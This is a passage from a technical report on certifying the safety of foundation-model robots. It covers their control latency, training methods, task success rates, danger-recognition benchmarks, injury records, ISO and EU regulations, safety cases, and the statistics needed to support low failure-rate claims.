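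Topham later helped lead work on the Global Mining Guidelines Group's system-safety guideline, which largely accepts the critics' point. It treats functional safety as one part of a wider assessment that includes human factors, emergencies and how systems work together, and criticises an exclusive focus on functional safety as "techno-centric". It also warns that people can gain false confidence because normal operation can be easier to understand than exceptions and error handling.

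ISO 17757 covers more than its list of failure modes, because ISO 12100 already requires designers to consider people's tasks. The practical weakness is that a team of engineers could assess those tasks without anyone who understands how controllers and pit workers behave under pressure. A certifier could require such a person on the team and ask for the assessment of each task as well as the failure rate of each stop function.

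## How foundation-model robots work and how often they fail

Failure rates for a foundation-model robot's motors, brakes and switches don't include mistakes by the network that chooses its movements. Published tests give a rough idea of how often such a network fails at its task, but much less information about how often it endangers someone.

### From pictures to movements

Most of these robots run a vision-language-action model. Developers nearly always build one by joining two networks, according to *HarnessPAI* (2026). A vision-language model, already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, interprets the scene and the instruction. A smaller network called the action head turns that interpretation into movements. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 has this structure, as do the models from the American company Physical Intelligence.

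The company's π0.7 model has about five billion adjustable numbers, 860 million of them in the action head. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it controls a robot with two arms:

1. The network receives the instruction, the positions of the robot's joints, the current camera images and up to six earlier frames from each camera, one second apart.
2. The action head starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a "chunk" of 50 small movements. Most of the robots make 50 movements a second, so a chunk lasts one second.
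3. A simple controller drives the motors through the first 15 or 25 movements.
4. The network computes a new chunk from newer images, and the robot switches to it.

The robot therefore gets a new plan two or three times a second. The developers trained the model to tolerate computing delays of up to 0.24 seconds. If a hand appears just after the network has received its images, the robot may not react for about three-quarters of a second (0.5 seconds until the next images and 0.24 to process them). An arm moving at half a metre per second would travel 37 centimetres in that time.

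The action head starts with random numbers, so the same images can lead to different movements, whereas a truck's object classifier gives the same output for the same images. To test this kind of robot, an engineer has to keep the random numbers the same in every run or repeat each scene many times.

### Learning from demonstrations and practice

Training begins with people operating robots by remote control while a computer records the images and movements. A training program then adjusts a neural network until the movements it produces resemble the recorded ones. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations for its 2025 model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*).

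The newer π0.7 also learned from videos of people and from failed attempts by earlier models. Staff scored the attempts for quality from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes so that the network could learn to tell good work from bad. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This makes good work more likely, but it doesn't block any action.

A robot trained only by imitation can make a small error that puts it in a position no demonstrator was ever in, which makes the next error more likely. Practice can help, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that random trial and error on real robots is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. Amin and colleagues therefore started with a robot that had already learned from demonstrations. People judged whether each of its attempts succeeded and sometimes took over to correct it.

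A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt incurs a large penalty. The value of a short series of movements, called its advantage, is

A = r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is the points scored during the movements and V is the predicted score from that moment to the end. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, so V is −100. Ten steps later it predicts 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. The training program labels movements with a high enough advantage as positive, and the robot's prompt then asks for positive movements.

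This score rewards finishing the task quickly. Passing a knife close to someone's hand doesn't lower the score unless the people judging the attempt count it as a failure. In the coffee-making test, the critical mistakes included dropping the filter holder and spilling coffee. A certifier should therefore ask to see the judges' instructions. The method also labels every human correction as positive, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts don't correct robots consistently.

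### Clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table in a kitchen it has never been in. A planning network divides the job into steps such as "pick up the plate", and the action model carries them out. In Physical Intelligence's training data, clearing a table meant putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The network learned this from the recordings, without an engineer writing it as a rule.

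Dirty plates are easy for the robot to handle because its training recordings contain many of them. But this table also has a steak knife, a half-full glass and a foil strip of tablets, and a child is reaching for a cup. The robot might throw the tablets away because the foil in its training data was usually rubbish. Nobody decided how it should carry the knife or how close its gripper may come to the child's hand. The developers could add a separate rule for each such case, but only if they had thought of it.

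Telling the robot to leave the tablets might not work either. If robots always did the same thing in a certain kind of scene during training, the network may repeat it and ignore the instruction. Ai and colleagues tested this by asking robots to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish tub. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, so a user can more easily tell it what to leave alone. But it will also throw away good dishes when asked, so something else has to screen out harmful instructions.

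Even a robot's developers can find it hard to explain where a behaviour came from. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a company post, describes asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The robot did part of the job after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers had not collected demonstrations of this task, but after a lot of searching they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from an outside collection.

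Failures can be just as hard to explain, which would make accidents difficult to investigate. In one test described in *HarnessPAI*, the results did not show whether a robot had failed because it misjudged the target's location, handled the contact badly or generated the wrong movement.

### How often robots finish the task

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms that had no laundry in their training data. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced remote operators, also folding shirts with those arms for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

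Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own model. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares several developers' models, including Physical Intelligence's older π0, with 50 attempts at each task involving unfamiliar objects. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives progress scores for the AI laboratory's own models. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks.

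| Model and test | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, various tasks | Often above 90% | 60–80% |
| π0, clearing dishes | 85% | 81% |
| ACT, an older method, clearing dishes | 86% | About 12% |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5, progress score | 0.83 | 0.70 for new tasks, 0.54 for new actions |

The contrast between π0 and ACT is good evidence that large pretrained models cope better with new objects. The exact percentages are less certain. For example, 81% cannot be a whole number of successes in 50 attempts, so the score presumably includes partial credit or averaging. π0 succeeded only about 40% of the time at unzipping a bag or folding shorts.

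Many published tests are even smaller. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a robot cleared a table in three steps, and the researchers repeated each task ten times. The new model scored 86.6% and the comparison model 73.3%, or 26 and 22 successful steps out of 30. Depending on how its four failed steps were distributed, the new model cleared the whole table in six to eight of its ten attempts. Users would care more about that completion rate than about the percentage of successful steps.

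A robot can be reliable at one task and still fail often at a similar one. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It picked objects up from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. These figures come from Google DeepMind's own charts.

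Tests in real homes are rarer than laboratory tests. *π0.5* (2025) describes robots putting dishes in the sink and laundry in a basket in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots succeeded consistently, and the developers concluded that their mock rooms were a fair substitute for real ones.

Mine operators would also want to know how long a robot can run before someone has to help it. The closest figures for these robots come from single runs, which don't give an average time between interventions. Amin and colleagues ran one robot for 13 hours making espresso, and another for more than two hours without interruption, folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. In separate tests, the espresso robot had a limit of 200 seconds per drink and succeeded at least 90% of the time. If it took all 200 seconds for every drink and failed at 10% of them, it would fail about 23 times in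 13 hours.

For comparison, Pronto's trucks hauled roughly 29,000 loads in eight months at one quarry, so a 10% failure rate would have meant about 2,900 failed trips. Some robots may already do far better at a single repeated task. A December 2026 headline on HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* credits the company RoboForce with 99.9% success, though that figure means little unless we know the task and the number of attempts.

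None of these rates measures danger. Most failures in Amin and colleagues' box-folding test were timeouts, which hurt nobody. A robot could also swing a heavy pan past someone's head and still complete its task perfectly. A certifier needs a separate count of unwanted contacts and near misses, along with the hours people spent within the robot's reach.

### Testing judgement about physical danger

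Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognise danger. The first version, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), consists of questions about images and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. The score is the proportion of answers that match people's judgements of what is safe.

ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and tasks with physical constraints. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) reports several gaps in leading models' performance, including one between text and other kinds of input. It also argues that closing these gaps will enable AI systems to meet functional-safety standards such as ISO 13849. That seems too optimistic. A model that met one dangerous situation an hour and recognised 99% of them would miss one every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at performance level d. A benchmark would need an enormous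 number of questions to measure a rate as low as that limit, and they would have to resemble what the robot meets at work.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planning model that instructs the action model. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and requests human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). This is closer to real work than answering questions about a photograph, because a model may correctly label a knife as dangerous and still instruct the robot to hand it over blade first.

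The planner also has to judge when each step is finished. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's latest planner correctly placed video frames into one of five stages of progress 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error rarely matters when a robot tidies toys, but it could easily make a cup of hot coffee overflow.

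Hansen and Xu also say that the planner stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it restart by itself once the area is clear. This is much like the exception mode on haul trucks, which in 2019 allowed two trucks to drive off as workers were boarding them. The robot's restart is safe only if the planner can distinguish a person who has left from one who has bent down behind a table.

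Google DeepMind does not present the model as a certified safeguard. Its earlier page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's approach also includes separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). In the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company forbids safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transport.

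Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, is less cautious than the model card and promotes the system as ideal for instructing robots in "volatile, hazardous environments". The two are compatible only if a malfunction in such an environment could not hurt anyone, so a certifier should go by the model card.

### Injuries and near misses

Most of the evidence on robot injuries comes from conventional factory robots, which repeat programmed movements. About five million are in use, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Their accident history goes back decades, and *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) begins with a 1979 case at a Ford factory in Michigan, where robots fetched parts from shelves.

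In March 2018 a 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell, the enclosed area around a group of robots, to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area and the robot struck and killed them, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. In 2019 a robotic arm seriously injured a worker who had gone inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed its interlocked door, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*.

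Nothing in either record suggests that a learned robot was involved, so these records can't be used to estimate how often foundation-model robots hurt people. They are still relevant because learned robots will also jam and need adjusting. Watching a few cycles would tell a worker even less about what a learned robot will do next.

A brief search for incidents involving newer robots found one near miss. In September 2026, a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree kicked during a test and almost hit an engineer in the face, according to the Greek news site iefimerida (2026). It is unclear whether a learned network, an operator's command or a broken part caused the kick. The search could easily have missed other incidents, especially those that companies record only internally.

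People's exposure to humanoid robots is growing quickly. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by HumanoidMegaHub. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Carmakers are also bringing humanoids into their factories (The Star, *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories*, 2026), and Agility Robotics has unveiled one designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

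Calculating an injury rate would require the hours each robot worked near people and a record of whether a learned network was controlling it at the time. Shipment figures are a poor substitute for those hours, and not every humanoid runs a foundation model.

### What a certifier loses without a mine

A mine can list the roads, weather and traffic in which its trucks may operate, but foundation-model robots appeal mainly because people can give them tasks nobody listed. A developer can't easily limit such a robot to the tasks it was trained on, because Ai and colleagues found it hard to determine which tasks their model's training data included. A certifier could approve a short list of tasks instead, but would have to test each one, since a robot that can unscrew a bulb may be unable to screw one in.

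A haul truck also has to avoid contact almost everywhere, so a separate monitor can stop it for any large solid object. A robot clearing a table has to touch things all the time, so its monitor would need to tell a cup from the hand holding it. Limiting the arm's speed and force would help, but even a slow, weak arm can hurt someone if it is holding a knife or a pan of hot oil.

The robot has no surveyed map showing where people may be. π0.7's camera history goes back only about six seconds, and the company's stationary robots have no rear camera. Someone who walked behind such a robot ten seconds ago may therefore be missing from every image the network receives. Extra sensors could cover that area, as long as they can stop the robot regardless of the network's output.

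Retraining can change all of this behaviour at once. In Amin and colleagues' box-folding test, the first round of practice raised the robot's success rate but reduced the number of boxes it finished per hour. The second round raised that number to roughly twice its original level. Each round used hundreds of attempts. Google DeepMind says its smallest model can adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, which are unlikely to include many encounters with people.

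Someone other than the developer may retrain the robot. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has let customers upload their own data, retrain its models and run them on their own robots over the internet. Two robots with the same hardware and original model could then behave differently, and the developer might have tested neither version.

Running the model remotely also brings back the problem of lost communications. A π0.7 chunk covers one second of movement on most of the robots and 2.5 seconds on the heavy industrial arms, so the robot needs a separate rule for what to do if the next chunk doesn't arrive. Holding still would usually be sensible, but a robot that held still while pouring from a kettle could overfill the cup.

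## Standards and laws for general-purpose robots

The maker of a foundation-model robot must prove different things today depending mostly on where the robot will work and whether it can stay upright without power, and much less on whether it learned its behaviour. The table gives the latest stage ISO lists for each of its main robot safety standards.

| Robot | Standard | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
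| Arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 |
| Wheeled robot in a factory or warehouse | ISO standard for industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| Humanoid or other balancing robot in a workplace closed to the public | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, under consultation |
| Robot in a home, shop or hotel | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement awaiting approval |

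These standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

### Robots in factories

ISO (2025) treats a robot as an "incomplete machine" in Part 1 of ISO 10218, because an arm has no particular job until someone gives it a gripper and a task. According to OEM Magazine, Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that install robots for particular jobs. The new edition puts more emphasis on the application, which includes the tool, its intended use and the safeguards. Someone who worked on the revision told Machine Design, in *Warning! Explicit Content*, that clearer requirements give buyers a baseline for comparing suppliers.

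A robot arm needs different safeguards for handling knives than for handling sponges. A single spoken instruction can switch a foundation-model robot from sponges to knives. The integrator therefore has to assess the risk from the most dangerous object the robot could pick up, or keep dangerous objects out of its reach.

The new edition also sorts robots into two classes, according to IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software. Very weak robots that pose no significant hazard usually need only performance level b for their control functions, and all others need a higher level. The edition incorporates three methods for protecting people near a moving robot, which ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring stops the robot before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but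 limits its force.

For separation monitoring, the minimum distance between person and robot is

S = v(t + b) + ut + d + C

where v is the person's speed, t is the time the sensors and controls take to react, b is the time the robot takes to stop, u is the robot's speed and d is its braking distance. C allows for measurement errors and for an arm reaching ahead of the body that the sensor detects. Engineers normally assume that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second.

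Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and stops in 0.3 seconds. The table compares a separate sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds with the robot's own network, which is assumed to have the delay of up to 0.74 seconds calculated earlier for π0.7.

| Part of the distance | Separate sensor | Robot's own network |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the robot | 0.64 m | 1.66 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 0.05 m | 0.37 m |
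| Robot moves while braking | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Reach and measurement error (assumed) | 1.30 m | 1.30 m |
| Total | 2.07 m | 3.41 m |

The larger distance would be enough only if the network never missed a person. Neither distance is practical for a robot clearing a table while someone sits at it, because the robot would have to stand still the whole time. It would need power and force limiting instead.

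ISO/TS 15066 limited the force on a trapped hand to 140 newtons and the pressure on the back of the hand to about 200 newtons per square centimetre. A padded gripper pressing with 100 newtons over two square centimetres exerts 50 newtons per square centimetre, which is within both limits. A knife point pressing with only 10 newtons over a hundredth of a square centimetre exerts 1,000, about five times the pressure limit. The safeguards therefore have to account for what the arm is holding.

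ISO 10218 provides no way to certify a network's decisions. A maker can still use the network to generate the robot's movements if conventional safety functions, such as the independent monitors described earlier, enforce the limits on speed, distance and force. Part 2 doesn't apply where the public or "non-working adults" have access (ISO, 2025), so a robot in a shop needs a different standard.

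### Robots among the public

For a shop or a home, that standard is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision extends to service robots in personal and commercial use but excludes medical robots. According to ISO, the final draft considers the conditions for physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety. The draft reached the formal approval stage in July 2025 but had not replaced the 2014 edition as of ISO's latest listing, so a maker cannot yet claim to meet it.

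ISO is also drafting a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to ISO's summary, service robots may be used with people of any age or ability. This makes force limits harder to set, because the figures in ISO/TS 15066 came from pain tests on healthy adults. A force that an adult worker can tolerate may injure a small child or a frail patient.

### Robots that fall when switched off

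A robot arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely by braking and cutting its power, but a humanoid that does the same may fall over. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its head moving at roughly 25 km/h. These figures are only illustrative, because a real robot's joints can bend or resist, but someone standing less than the robot's height from its feet would be in danger.

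The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by the British trade association MTA, explains why balancing robots needed their own standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces. Some of these robots were already working in industry when the proposal was written.

The committee draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the many humanoids now going to theme parks and other public venues. ISO points to ISO 13482 for use outside those workplaces. European standards bodies began work on adopting the new standard in January 2026, according to DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1*, but a committee draft can still change a great deal.

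A balancing robot could respond to a stop command by kneeling or sitting before it cuts the power to its joints. This takes time, and the computer, motors and battery have to keep working until it finishes. The maker also has to decide what happens if one of them fails first. Dampers that slow the fall would help, as would keeping people further away than the robot's height.

Many humanoids balance using learned networks, which makes it harder to leave learning out of the safety function. On a fixed arm, a simple circuit can override the network and apply the brakes, but on a humanoid the same circuit could stop the network that is keeping the robot upright. A conventional balance controller could take over, but the maker would have to test it from awkward positions, such as halfway up a step while carrying a heavy box.

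### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the new regulation requires an outside body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

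A robot that uses a neural network to detect people and trigger the brakes needs an outside assessment of that learned safety system. If the network instead chooses the robot's movements, while a conventional sensor and logic unit stop the robot when someone comes too close, the network probably doesn't make an outside assessment necessary, although other rules apply to the sensor and logic unit. Makers therefore have a strong incentive to keep learning out of the safety function.

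That is sensible where a simple sensor can measure the danger. It could also discourage a maker from adding a learned detector that recognises a hand behind a cup, even if the conventional sensor cannot detect the hand. One solution would be to let the learned detector trigger extra stops but not cancel any.

"Self-evolving" is unclear because most networks stop learning before they are sold. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, thinks the rule covers these networks too, since their behaviour still comes from training. This interpretation fits the risk better, because a network that no longer learns can still mistake a child for furniture. But Intertek sells assessments, and the European Commission has not settled the question. By November 2026, the group writing the official guide had not agreed on its text about AI safety functions or finished its explanation of autonomous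 mobile machines, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The regulation's other requirements still apply when a network is outside the safety function. Several of them would be easier for a haul truck to meet than for a general-purpose robot:

- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not perform actions beyond its "defined task and movement space". A truck's task is to carry ore inside a geofence. A robot maker could define its task as "housework", but would then have to assess the risks of all the housework the robot might do.
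- Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. A home robot would have to rely on detection.
- Where a machine needs a remote supervisor, it must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. The supervisor may start it only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.
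- Software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour must record data on their safety decisions, and the records must last a year. This could help investigators determine why a detector missed someone, but only authorities checking compliance can demand the data.

The rules on stopping can accommodate balancing robots. An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and may trigger protective movements, such as kneeling. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop device if the device would not reduce the risk. That exception shouldn't apply to humanoids, because a stop that makes the robot sit down could still prevent an injury.

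After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. An automatic machine may restart by itself after other stops, but only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. The haul trucks' exception mode could meet that condition on an empty road, but did not in the December 2019 boarding near miss.

Retraining is harder to classify. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety enough to require certain kinds of new protective measures. A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If a robot maker planned for customers to retrain the network, the retraining might not count as substantial, so the original risk assessment would have to cover it, even though the maker may never see the customers' data.

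Some home robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances covered by the European rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a humanoid that does the dishes counts as an appliance. Those rules also cover safety, but a maker would need to settle which rules apply before designing its tests.

### The AI Act and the argument over delay

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally covered machinery directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), most of the requirements for high-risk AI in machines will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can show that they comply by using standards written for the AI Act, once these are available.

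Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation criticise the change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026). They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They fear the new requirements will be weaker than the old ones, and argue that technical standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

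Their worry about the content is reasonable, since nobody has seen the final text. Their complaint about a two-year gap is less convincing, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. Machinery will fall behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, also points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements still apply to machines with AI.

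The law also clarifies that an AI component fulfils a safety function if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, rather than only to automate a task. But a component can also count as a safety component if its failure endangers people. A network controlling a robot that holds a pan of hot oil could therefore qualify, even if its maker calls it "automation".

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four European associations of equipment makers asked to change the Machinery Regulation's timetable. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions because they could not choose a safety design while the meaning of the rules was uncertain. The trade union confederation replied that outside assessment was crucial for AI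 safety functions and that a delay would put more non-compliant machines on the market.

The associations dropped the AI request in early 2026 without giving a reason. They still sought a delay to December 2027 for cybersecurity, saying compliance could cost more than a million euros per platform architecture. The July 2026 law did not change the January 2027 start date, and IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists no other amendment that does.

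The manufacturers' complaint about the unfinished guide is fair, because they need it before they design a product, and ten weeks before the rules apply is too late. But uncertainty about a new technology is also a good reason for an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and scientific knowledge until harmonised standards appear.

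### The United States and China

No US agency approves industrial robots before sale. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specific to robots and relies on general duties, such as guarding machines and protecting workers from recognised hazards. American industry adopts ISO 10218 as ANSI R15.06, and a new version came out in 2025. For household robots, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous product but does not approve products before sale. A maker in the United States therefore has more freedom to choose its evidence of safety, but may have to defend that choice in court after an accident.

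China's industry ministry set up a committee for humanoid and embodied-AI standards in late 2025. The framework it published in early 2026 has six areas, including complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The framework helps determine which standards to write, but it is not itself a test for robots. A certifier would need the individual standards, with their limits and test methods, to judge how China treats a learned controller.

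### Making a safety case

A maker that can neither keep the network out of the safety function nor surround it with simple limits must argue that the network itself is safe enough. The best template is UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. Developers using it write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor checks the case, and the developers must monitor the vehicles in service and revise the case if their assumptions turn out to be wrong.

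UL 4600 does not require a set number of test miles. Its approach could suit robots because a maker can base its safety argument on the particular dangers of its product. For a robot that clears tables, part of the safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not carry knives near people | Tests of a separate blade detector with many knives, grips and lighting conditions | A knife under a napkin that the detector misses |
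| Contact with the arm does not injure anyone | Measurements of force and pressure at every exposed surface | A sharp object in the gripper |
| Retraining does not make the robot more dangerous | The same tests on every new version | A customer's version that nobody tested |

The last column matters because people writing a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Robot manufacturers could make the same mistake after thousands of successful demonstrations. An assessor should be free to add tests, and the manufacturer should not be able to replace an assessor because it dislikes the results.

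## How much operating experience a safety claim needs

A company writing a safety case will want to cite the hours its machines have run without hurting anyone. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare the accident in question is.

### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous events happen at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of running for T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

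This chance is 5% when λT is about 3, so a machine with a true rate of 3/T or higher would have at most a 5% chance of recording no events in time T. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate, and this shortcut the rule of three. After 3,000 hours without an event, for example, the bound is one event per 1,000 hours. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from this record alone.

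Rio Tinto's figure for its driverless trucks, 0.27 near misses per million hours, is a convenient target. To show a rate below it, a fleet needs 3 ÷ 0.27, or about 11 million hours without a near miss. If the fleet has one near miss, it needs about 4.7 ÷ 0.27, or nearly 18 million hours in total.

| Fleet | Hours per year | Time needed with no events | Time needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
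| 50 trucks, 6,000 hours each | 300,000 | 37 years | 59 years |
| 1,000 trucks, 6,000 hours each | 6 million | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 robots, 2,000 hours each | 2 million | 5.6 years | 8.8 years |

A mine with 50 trucks would probably scrap them long before it could prove such a low rate. Several mines could pool their records, but only if they all counted near misses the same way.

Good machines can fail this test too. A fleet with a true rate of exactly 0.27 near misses per million hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through 11 million hours without one. At a tenth of that rate, its chance would be 74%. In practice, a company needs a machine several times safer than the target it wants to prove.

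### New sites, updates and retraining

The rule holds only if the machine and its working conditions stay the same. Few fleets could keep both unchanged for 11 million hours.

Suppose a fleet has run that long without a near miss at dry mines, where it rained heavily 2% of the time. The record includes only about 220,000 hours of heavy rain, so the bound for those conditions is 13.5 near misses per million hours. If it rains heavily 20% of the time at the next mine, the overall rate for the same trucks could be as high as 2.7, ten times the original bound. Jimblebar's slides on wet roads are a good reason to take the difference in rainfall seriously.

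A software update changes the machine. Mines retest their trucks after updates, but a few weeks of tests can't replace millions of hours of operating experience.

In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi on a public road slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, limits the recall to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. Those dates suggest that the August update introduced the fault. If so, the miles Waymo's cars had driven on earlier versions could not have revealed it.

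The repair may not have worked either. Most of the school-bus violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This also makes it less certain that the fault was limited to those versions.

Frequent retraining leaves even less time to test each version. The 1,000 robots in the table would operate for about 167,000 hours a month. If their maker retrained the network monthly, a month without an event would only support an upper bound of 18 events per million hours, 67 times Rio Tinto's figure. A year without an event would lower the bound to 1.5, but that bound would apply to the average of twelve versions, and the robots run only the latest.

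### What earlier evidence is worth

A company knows a lot about its machine before it starts operating, and some of that knowledge still applies after an update. Engineers have long disagreed about how much this knowledge should count toward a safety claim.

The problem is most severe for systems that must almost never fail. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) traces the pair's work on it to requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets such a requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 copies running day and night. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) had warned that requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the limit of the state of the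 art, and that developers did not usually demonstrate rigorously that they had met them.

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level. It also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. US traffic deaths were then about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives the smaller figure, about 270 million miles without a death. Existing test fleets would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving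 alone could not prove the cars safe before release.

Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that the crash rate might be the more important measure because seat belts and airbags would still protect people in a driverless car. Bishop (2016) estimated in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year.

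This is a sensible way to get evidence sooner if the proportion of crashes that kill someone stays about the same. That is less certain for a haul truck or a household robot, because the people it might hit have no seat belts or airbags. A robot could also bump into people less often than an earlier model but do more harm each time, perhaps because it now carries hot pans.

Later researchers used Bayesian statistics, which start from a degree of confidence and update it with each new piece of evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of those researchers, describes this as more realistic than judging a car only by the miles it has driven, because nobody would develop one without taking many precautions first. It also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how confident someone was beforehand.

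Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot's design either works and causes 0.027 dangerous events per million hours, or contains a serious mistake and causes 2.7. Tests and analysis have made its engineers 90% confident that it works. After one million hours without an event, the chance of a serious mistake falls from 10% to 0.8%. If the engineers had started with only 50% confidence, it would have fallen to 6.5%.

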